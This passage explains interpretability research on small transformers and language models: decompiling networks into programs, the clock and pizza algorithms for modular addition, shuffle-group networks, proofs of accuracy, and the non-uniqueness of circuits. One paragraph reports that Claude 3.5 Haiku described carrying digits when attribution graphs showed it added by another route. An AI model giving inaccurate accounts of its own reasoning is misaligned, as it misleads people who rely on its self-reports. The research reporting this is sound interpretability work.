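The next step is to try replacing the learned matrices and MLPs with named primitives from a small library. One primitive, "k = q", selects positions where the key equals the query, and another selects the position just before the current one. A third takes a list of numbers and keeps only the largest. If no primitive fits a matrix, the method simplifies its entries and a person interprets them. If none fits an MLP, a person looks at how its output changes with its input. Often no primitive fits. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP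 operations.

Finally, Huang and colleagues keep the shortest program that gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the answers agree at every scored position, and the program is compared with the network's answers even where the network is wrong. Because this test compares only outputs, it would provide little evidence about the mechanism on its own. The stronger evidence is that most of the program comes from the network's weights, and that the pruning tested which parts mattered.

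The last step, substituting primitives, lowered the match below the threshold in two of the published programs, from 92% to 80% and from 94% to 86%. For each of these tasks, the team also extracted a program from another network, and that program's match stayed above 90%.

### Which networks could be translated?

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on 11 algorithmic problems and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For the languages, the network had to give every symbol that could come next. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they tried many settings and kept the network that generalised best.

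| Kind of task | Handles longer inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | yes | 8 | 8 | sorting, counting, copying without repeats |
| Algorithmic | no | 3 | 0 | binary addition, parity, copying with repeats |
| Formal language | yes | 14 | 9 | brackets nested to depth 2, 4 or 12 |
| Formal language | no | 3 | 0 | even-length strings with an even number of 1s |

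One task was to find the most frequent letter in a string. The team trained a one-layer network, whose exact translation had 56 lines, and a four-layer network, whose translation had the 16,201,616 lines calculated above. Both shrank to the same three lines:

a1 = aggregate(all positions, token)

scores = project(a1, same symbol)

prediction = softmax(scores)

The first line averages the tokens, which gives the frequency of each letter. The second line uses these frequencies as scores for the answer, so the program outputs the most frequent letter. Almost all of the four-layer network was unnecessary for this task.

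The program translated from the sorting network was less familiar. The RASP program that Lindner and colleagues compiled counts, for each number, how many are no larger, and moves every number to its place in a single step. The trained network writes its answer one number at a time. Its program attends to numbers slightly larger than the last one written, then writes the one with the most weight.

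### Brackets to depth four

The program for brackets shows how a network can track nesting without keeping a running total. In this task "a" opens a bracket, "b" closes one, and at most four can be open at once. The program has four lines:

a1 = aggregate(all positions so far, token)

new_a1 = element-wise operation on a1

scores = project(new_a1, same symbol)

prediction = sigmoid(scores)

The sigmoid function converts each score separately, so several symbols can count as allowed. The first line gives the frequencies of "a", "b" and a marker that stands at the start of every input. From these the second line works out what can come next:

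- "a" can follow if frequency of a − frequency of b < 4 × frequency of the start marker.
- "b" can follow if a is more frequent than b.
- The string can end if a and b are equally frequent.

After "a a b" there are four tokens including the start marker, so the frequencies are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for "a" and 1/4 for "b". The difference between "a" and "b" is 1/4, which is less than 4 × 1/4, so another "a" can follow. A "b" can follow too, because "a" is more frequent than "b", but the string can't end yet. The table compares this with other inputs.

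| Text so far | Start marker | a | b | What can come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | a, end |
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | a, b |
| a a | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | a, b |
| a a b | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | a, b |
| a a b b | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | a, end |
| a a a a | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | b |

The start marker occurs exactly once, so its frequency is 1 divided by the length of the text. Dividing the frequencies of the other symbols by this frequency gives their counts. In the last row, four brackets are open, and the program rules out a fifth open bracket because 4/5 is not less than 4 × 1/5.

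This explanation slightly simplifies the network. No primitive matched the MLP in the second line, so people inferred the three rules from its outputs on sample inputs. Exact counting would get every string right, whereas the network makes at least one mistake on 1.7% of strings longer than 100 symbols. The program also ignores order. It would allow a string to end after "b a" because the two letters are equally frequent, even though a bracket can't close before it opens. All the inputs in the experiment were correctly nested, so this error never came up. The bracket program that Weiss and colleagues wrote by hand separately checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

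### The induction rule again

In another task the network reads a list without repeats, such as "14 23 6 9", followed by a separator, and then has to copy it. Leaving out the special cases for the beginning and end, the extracted program is:

s1 = select(key position = query position − 1)

previous = aggregate(s1, token)

s2 = select(previous at the key = token at the query)

next = aggregate(s2, token)

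The first two lines do the job of the earlier head in an induction circuit, and the last two do the job of the induction head. If the network has already written "14 23", the third line finds the position whose previous token is "23", and the fourth retrieves the "6" at that position. The induction rule was not specified in advance as something to look for, although the library of primitives already contained both comparisons.

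The program also shows why repeated tokens are a problem. If "23" occurred twice in the list, the third line would find two positions and the fourth would mix the tokens at those positions. For lists in which single tokens may repeat but pairs may not, the extracted programs match the last two tokens instead of one. At step 3,300 of training, the network made two separate comparisons and added their scores. By the end, an MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable, and a single select line compared these combinations. Accuracy on long inputs was above 99% at both points.

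### Why a program covers more inputs than a circuit

A circuit often depends on a sentence template. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has heads that act "at the second 'John'" or "at the last word", descriptions that make sense only for sentences of that form. The problem is worse for the copying task, because the token to copy could be anywhere in the list. A circuit drawn position by position would need a connection from every position in the list, and a longer list would need a new circuit. In the program, one select line specifies the condition for attending to a position, wherever that position is.

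A circuit also shows which parts matter but not what they compute, whereas every line of a program is an operation. A program therefore depends less on where in the network the operation happens. The team trained ten networks with different random seeds to find the most frequent letter. Pruning left seven different graphs of connections, but all ten produced the same program.

The distinction isn't absolute, since the method begins by finding a circuit. That circuit keeps or removes each connection at all positions together, so it isn't tied to a template either, and it becomes a program once each of its parts has a readable operation. A program without position numbers can run on an input of any length, but Huang and colleagues compared programs with networks only up to length 150, so their agreement on longer inputs is untested.

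### What does a failed translation show?

Huang and colleagues attribute most failures to the networks. They think a network that can't handle longer inputs probably relies on entangled shortcuts, and that no short program exists for the method to find. Some of their results support this. Most of the failed networks still needed many connections when the team kept the original layer norm, so the linear assumption wasn't the only obstacle.

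But the method can also miss a simple program. A network trained on brackets nested to depth three got every test string right, including the long ones, but the method failed on it. A short program for this language exists, because changing the 4 to a 3 in the depth-four program produces one. The network may compute the answer in some other way, or it may run something equally simple that uses the division in layer norm, which the method removes. We can't tell which from the failure. The researchers acknowledge that their method could overlook a short program and consider this uncommon, but it failed on five of the 14 languages that the networks had learned to handle at greater lengths. According to theory, one of the five has no program of the relevant kind, so at least that failure has another explanation.

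Whether a network can be decompiled also depends on the range of inputs the program has to match. The team took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and mostly useless beyond length 100, and looked for programs that matched them only on the short inputs. Three of the six could then be decompiled, so the earlier attempts had failed at least partly because the programs had to reproduce erratic answers on long inputs. The other three still could not be decompiled, even on inputs where their answers were correct.

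Repeating the training with ten seeds per task weakened the pattern further. All ten networks trained to copy lists without repeated pairs generalised to longer inputs, but only seven could be decompiled. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, two networks could be decompiled even though none of the ten met the team's standard for generalising. Generalising to longer inputs makes successful translation much more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Successful translation is good evidence that a network contains a short program, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

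*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids entangled mechanisms by changing the network before training. In its Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number with its own place in the residual stream. By the end of training, each attention head must pick exactly one position, and each small MLP usually takes two inputs. The researchers then test whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as always looking one position back, and search for a formula that fits each MLP. This design makes programs easier to extract, but because the network was built to contain them, they can't show what an ordinary transformer learns.

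### Does this work for language models?

The networks that Huang and colleagues decompiled had at most four layers, and each had learned a single task. The networks also used absolute positions, with a separate learned vector for each position, while most current language models represent position differently. The researchers think it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, which has to learn grammar and facts about the world as well as algorithms. A language model might contain short programs for particular tasks, and induction heads are a reason to think so, but the team has not tested this.

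Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried a less complete translation on language models, including GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They recorded where each attention head attends in simple stories and gave a summary to another language model, which wrote a Python function to predict the pattern from the text. To score the function, they compared the predicted and real attention weights at each position, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head divides its attention 0.8 to 0.2 and the program predicts 1 to 0, the score is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%.

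With the best program for each head, the average score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama, though an appendix gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The best program for a head was usually written for a different head, as it was for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2. Many heads evidently follow similar patterns, and a common one is to attend mainly to the first token.

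The researchers then replaced the heads' own attention patterns with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Replacing only 5–10% of the heads with programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000%. On question-answering tests, 30–40% of the original patterns could be replaced without a significant drop in accuracy.

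On the question-answering tests, simply removing the same heads did about as little harm as replacing them with programs until roughly half the heads in GPT-2 and a third of those in TinyLlama were gone. Up to that point, the models' good performance mainly shows that they didn't need those heads for the tests. The programs did clearly better than removal only after that, when the replacements reached heads that mattered more.

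These programs also leave most of the model untranslated. They predict where a head attends, which the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues take as given, but the original weights still determine what the head copies, and the MLPs are unchanged. Each program works directly from the text and may use ordinary language-processing software to label parts of speech or find grammatical relations, whereas the head has only the vectors that earlier layers have produced. A program can therefore predict a head's attention correctly but compute it in a completely different way. D-RASP programs differ in this respect because Huang and colleagues derive them from the weights that compute the attention.

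## What if the network's algorithm is not the one people would write?

The decompiler that Huang and colleagues built looks for operations that people have listed in advance, and often none of them fits. For example, a network can do arithmetic in an unfamiliar way. Addition modulo p wraps around at p, as hours do on a clock, so 10 plus 3 is 1 when p = 12. A person would write a program that adds the two numbers and subtracts p if the total is at least p. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and found that it uses a different method.

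### Addition by rotation

The network treats each number as an angle. Picture the numbers from 0 to p − 1 on a circle, where adding 1 always means turning by k/p of a full turn. The whole number k is the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and wrapping around needs no separate rule, because a full turn ends where it began. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. With w = 2πk/p, it looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) in the token vectors and combines them:

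cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, it then turns back by the angle for c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This last step is only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights for each c. The result is 1, the largest value a cosine can have, when c is the right answer. The network does this for several frequencies and adds the results:

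score of c = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Take p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, where the right answer is 2.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads by 0.69. With both frequencies it leads by 2.5, because the answers that come close at one frequency score badly at the other. Extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is large. With p = 113, a single frequency gives a lead of only 0.0015, which a little noise could erase. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which give a lead of about 2.4 if they all count equally.

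The formula closely matches the network term by term. Along one direction in the MLP, the activations for k = 14 were roughly 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), close to the equal and opposite coefficients that the identity requires. The sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with that sum reduced the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%.

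The description also explained a sudden improvement during training. The network saw 30% of all pairs and soon memorised them, but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only its five final frequencies, and how much worse it did without them. To make these measurements, they had to know how the network adds. They found that the rotation mechanism had been growing since about pass 1,400, and that the sudden improvement came later, as training removed what remained of the memorised answers.

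Trigonometry may make the algorithm look stranger than it is. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the underlying idea is to represent numbers as rotations and perform one after the other. That is also a symbolic description, though not the one people started with. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, use the algorithm as an example of how much learned algorithms can differ from classical models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating diffusion model that had learned modular addition with images, so the idea isn't limited to transformers that read tokens.

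### The clock and the pizza

The rotation algorithm multiplies activations that depend on a by activations that depend on b. Attention can help because it multiplies a value from one token by a weight that may depend on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention weights at a constant, so attention could only add the two vectors. The network still learned to add modulo 59 and arranged the numbers in circles, but it used a different algorithm. The researchers call the rotation algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza.

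The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, much like a cut through a pizza. To find the sum, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The MLP does this using approximate absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. The score becomes

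pizza score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor makes the right answer's lead depend on how far apart the two numbers are. The second factor is the clock's score. The table gives the right answer's lead, with k = 1, for three pairs that all add up to 2 modulo 5.

| a and b | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

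The pizza algorithm fails completely when two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. A network can reduce the problem by using several circles, each with a different frequency, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

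Both kinds of network get every answer right, so Zhong and colleagues used two measures other than accuracy to tell them apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. The responses match if the network only adds the two vectors, but generally differ if it multiplies them. Distance irrelevance takes the spread of the right answers' scores among pairs with the same difference a − b and divides it by the spread among all pairs. A low value means the difference largely determines the score, as the pizza formula predicts.

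| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention between fully constant and fully normal. As the share of normal attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks may combine the two. However, the comparison covers only networks that arrange numbers in circles, and 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task did so. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of those algorithms unexplained.

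Even the label "pizza" turned out to be incomplete. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined another network with constant attention and found that the clock formula fitted its scores better than the pizza formula (an R² of 0.98 against 0.86). When they isolated the part of the ReLU that acts as an absolute value, the pizza formula fitted better (0.99 against 0.85). The network does run the pizza algorithm, but most of its neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This second response contributes most to the right answer where the pizza algorithm is weakest, so the combined scores look like a clock's and would, on their own, suggest the wrong algorithm.

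Yip and colleagues also explained how the MLP finds the angle of the sum. Each neuron has its own phase φ, and together the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here k includes the factor 2π/p, and φ ranges over the full circle. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. If this account is right, the phase in a neuron's output weights should be twice the phase in its input weights. In the trained network, this relation held almost perfectly.

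Clock and pizza may still be versions of one algorithm at a more abstract level. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each neuron is active when the answer belongs to a certain set of numbers, roughly those close together on the circle for its frequency. Several such sets overlap only at the right answer. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, as it did in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs.

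McCracken and colleagues compare the relation to that between breadth-first search and the different programs that implement it. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the findings, but we still need the distinction between clock and pizza, because only the more detailed description predicts that numbers on opposite sides of a circle will cause trouble. Whether two networks "use the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed we want the description to be.

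### A dispute about shuffling

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set whose elements combine in pairs according to certain rules, including that every element has an inverse. Another group consists of the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine shuffles and proposed that they use a general form of the rotation algorithm. Mathematicians can represent each element g of a group by a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The proposed algorithm looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by

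trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

where the trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, as it is for the right answer. For modular addition ρ(a) is a rotation and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), the clock's score. In a network trained on five-card shuffles, scores calculated from just two such representations explained 84.8% of the variance. Using only this part of the scores reduced the test loss by 70%.

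Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons only sort shuffles into blocks, called cosets. For example, one block contains the 24 shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 3.

A neuron can use such blocks to check one fact about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves a card from place 1 to place 5. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card from place 1 to place m, and the second moves a card from place n to place 5. The combined shuffle does this exactly when m = n. In their example, the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the neuron receives the value of one place minus the value of the other. If the result isn't zero, the combined shuffle doesn't move that card to place 5, so the network can lower the score of every answer that does.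 There are 25 such facts, which are more than enough to identify any shuffle.

According to Stander and colleagues, the coset account also explains most of the evidence for the matrix algorithm. A network that counts how many blocks two shuffles share produces scores that correlate with the traces without multiplying any matrices. They found no sign of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except for the simplest representation, in which every matrix is just 1 or −1. They also changed the networks to test the coset account's predictions. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the hidden layer left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%, as expected if the two have to cancel. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value reduced the loss, which makes sense if only the difference from zero matters.

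Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but neither had worked out how they fit together. In many of the networks, there are neurons for every combination of starting place and final place, and all of them use the same set of values. A version with three cards shows why this matters. Let the first shuffle move the cards in places 1, 2 and 3 to places 2, 3 and 1, and let the second swap places 1 and 2. Together they leave the card from place 1 where it was and swap the other two. If the places have the values 1, 0 and −1, the nine neurons take these values after ReLU:

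| | Card from place 1 | Card from place 2 | Card from place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in place 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in place 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ends in place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Apart from an amount that is the same for all answers, each possible answer's score is lowered by the sum of its three entries. For the right answer (1 to 1, 2 to 3, 3 to 2), that sum is 0. Leaving every card in place lowers the score by 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, and every other wrong answer lowers it by 1 or 2. This works in general because the differences along any answer add up to zero before ReLU. Unless they are all zero, at least one is positive, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. This would not be guaranteed if different neurons used different values.

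The unified account also explains the older observation that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of the five-card shuffles much more often than another of the same dimension. A full set requires at least 25 neurons for the first representation and at least 100 for the second.

### Testing an explanation with a proof

Both accounts of the shuffling networks had support from experiments that changed the network. Wu and colleagues took a network that the coset account couldn't describe, repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on it, and got results in the same direction as the originals. Such tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak support for it.

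They therefore used a stricter test, which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The aim is to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of its inputs right. Running the network on every input proves this without any understanding of how it works. A correct explanation should make a shorter proof possible, because it shows which cases are alike and which parts don't matter. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

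Gross and colleagues used an explanation of how small transformers find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. The explanation is that these networks attend more strongly to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Running one network on all 64⁴ inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and proves an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used part of the explanation needed about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed 95.3%. One that relied on it more heavily needed about 2²¹ and guaranteed 70.2%. Relying on the explanation greatly reduced the computation, but it also weakened the guarantee because the explanation didn't capture every detail of the networks.

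For the shuffling networks, the proof has four steps:

1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer leads in the ideal network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of them right.

Under the unified account, the ideal network is symmetrical, so a single run gives the lead for every input. If the explanation is false, the ideal network is too far from the real one, and the proof guarantees little or nothing. Anything it does guarantee is still true, because step 3 uses the real weights.

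Wu and colleagues applied the test to 100 networks. The coset account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of them. The unified account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. When the researchers examined these failures, they often found that the account was wrong about the network, because the neurons used different values or some combinations of places were missing.

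But a failed proof doesn't refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic in turning the coset account into a proof. Worst-case assumptions also add up quickly. Yip and colleagues could prove only upper bounds of 48% to 70% on the error of their integral, depending on the frequency, when the actual error was 3% to 5%. The method is best used to support explanations, and so far researchers have applied it only to very small networks. Even a successful proof doesn't rule out a different explanation that supports an equally good proof.

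### How do language models add?

Language models learn ordinary addition from general text, and nobody has a complete formula for how they add. Three studies of models released between 2021 and 2024 describe the method differently.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) traced arithmetic in several models to a small set of MLP neurons. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or a number with a certain remainder, and raises the scores of the answers that fit. No single pattern is enough to determine the answer, but the neurons' combined effect usually favours the right one. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor simply remember the answers.

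Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more regular structure in three models. They approximated the vector for a number *a* with a linear term in *a* plus cosines and sines that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Each cosine and sine pair traces a circle, which the linear term stretches into a helix. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers gives the last digit, and the linear term gives the approximate size. They propose that the models combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, much as the clock algorithm combines angles. Interventions on the helix changed the answers as expected, but the researchers didn't isolate the step that combines the helices.

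Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is about 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. The estimate replaces carrying the one, and it only has to be accurate to within about five.

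These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The helix describes how models store numbers, while the heuristics describe what single neurons do with them. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 could respond to numbers ending in 6, and one that reads the straight part of the helix could respond to a range of numbers. Haiku's two paths use the same two kinds of information. Similarly, descriptions of the shuffling networks in terms of single neurons and in terms of matrices both turned out to be partly right.

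Nikankin and colleagues disagree with Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly about whether the heuristics fit together as one algorithm. Both groups studied GPT-J, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement. In the small networks, researchers settled such questions by checking that the coefficients matched the identities and that the explanation held for every input. Until someone does the same for a language model, "bag of heuristics" is a safer summary of how these models add than "clock", though "clock" is plausible.

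Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had added the two numbers. It described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. That method gives the right answer for every sum, so correct answers alone could not show that the description was false. But the graph showed no sign of carrying. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop a separate method for producing an answer directly. Its description might still be accurate when it writes out the working, because each written digit then becomes part of the input for the next.

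## Can several descriptions fit the same network equally well?

Researchers disagree about how language models add partly because more than one description fits the experiments. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together allow only one set of parameter values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria for a given network and behaviour. Papers on circuits often refer to "the circuit" for a task as if there could be only one, but they rarely state this assumption.

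A description of a network can fail to be unique in four ways. Researchers who start from the network's components may find several circuits that reproduce the behaviour, or several interpretations of a single circuit. Researchers who start from an algorithm may find that several algorithms align with the network, or that one algorithm aligns with it in several places.

### Counting every explanation

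Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough for a computer to try all or nearly all candidate descriptions. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

The bottom-up search ran every possible subset of neurons and connections as its own network and kept those that made no errors. It then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the neuron's activations. The top-down search took two formulas for XOR, tried every way of assigning their steps to neurons, and kept the assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

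| What might have been unique | What they found |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits without errors |
| The reading of a circuit | 536 per circuit on average, 45,543 in total |
| The algorithm | both formulas fitted perfectly |
| The place | 159 placements of the two formulas |

These numbers include trivial differences as well as serious ones. For instance, the search did not require circuits to be minimal, so a working circuit with one harmless connection added counts as a second circuit. Choosing the sparsest explanation would remove many duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that more than one explanation still remained.

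For another XOR network of the same size, they list the results in more detail. Of 56 possible formulas, four fitted the network, in 12 placements. Two of the four are:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

By the rules of logic, these two are the same formula written in two ways, and their placements use the same pairs of neurons. Where one has a variable for "A and B", the other has a variable for "not (A and B)", so both give the same prediction for every swap. The remaining two formulas add a redundant check that at least one input is 1. One could reasonably count all four as the same algorithm. The more interesting difference is between placements, which can match "A or B" with either of two neurons.

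The same network had 59 working circuits with 114,230 readings between them. One of those circuits had 24 readings. In half of them a certain neuron computes "not both", and in the other half it computes "neither". The readings differ in where they divide the neuron's activation into 0 and 1:

| Inputs | Activation | Divided at −0.003 | Divided at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
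| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | in between | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | not both | neither |

The neuron distinguishes three cases but a logic gate has only two values, so each reading merges two of the cases. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) but give this neuron the value it has on (0, 0). The answer can't change under the "not both" reading, because the neuron's variable keeps the same value, but it may change under the "neither" reading, because the variable changes. An interchange intervention like this could therefore count against one of the readings, or show that the neuron is better described as counting the 1s.

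The criterion for readings required only that each neuron's values follow from those of the neurons below it, without any such interventions. This probably helps explain why the bottom-up search accepted 114,230 explanations of this network and the top-down search only 12, though the two searches also considered different candidates. The top-down test could also be stricter. IIA, as Méloux and colleagues define it, swaps one variable at a time, so swapping two at once might eliminate some of the remaining placements.

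### Does the problem shrink in realistic networks?

Méloux and colleagues repeated the count for networks of different sizes, trained on various two-input gates. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the bottom-up search and from 8 to 3,700 in the top-down search. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading. The bottom-up totals are too low because the team tried only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

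Training had mixed effects:

- Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations per network, but the decrease levelled off after four gates.
- Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of places where each one fitted.
- Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29. But the number of readings per circuit rose so much that the total number of readings went up from 107,000 to 285,000.

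The effect of extra gates suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. A network with more neurons than it needs can do the same task in several ways, and giving it more tasks leaves less spare capacity. Language models have very many neurons but also do very many tasks, so we can't tell from these results which effect is stronger in them.

The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It was too large to search fully, so they searched only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so if the earlier layers contain at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

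### Different circuits that do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in real language models by asking whether a model copies rare and common words with different mechanisms. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, or from a control set that mixed the bands. The researchers drew three separate samples for each of these five conditions and extracted a circuit from each sample. They did this for five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which gave the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

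The similarity between two circuits was measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Every circuit was also tested on words from the other conditions.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
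| Pythia-410m | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency bands share only 37% of their connections, but two circuits for the same band share only 39%. Nearly all of the difference between bands therefore comes from the extraction method. The circuits also work almost as well on words from other bands as on words from their own. The low overlap between a circuit for rare words and one for common words is therefore not good evidence that the model has two mechanisms.

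The averages obscure an exception in Pythia-1.4b, where circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. That seems right, but the 20-point gap still means the circuits are not fully interchangeable.

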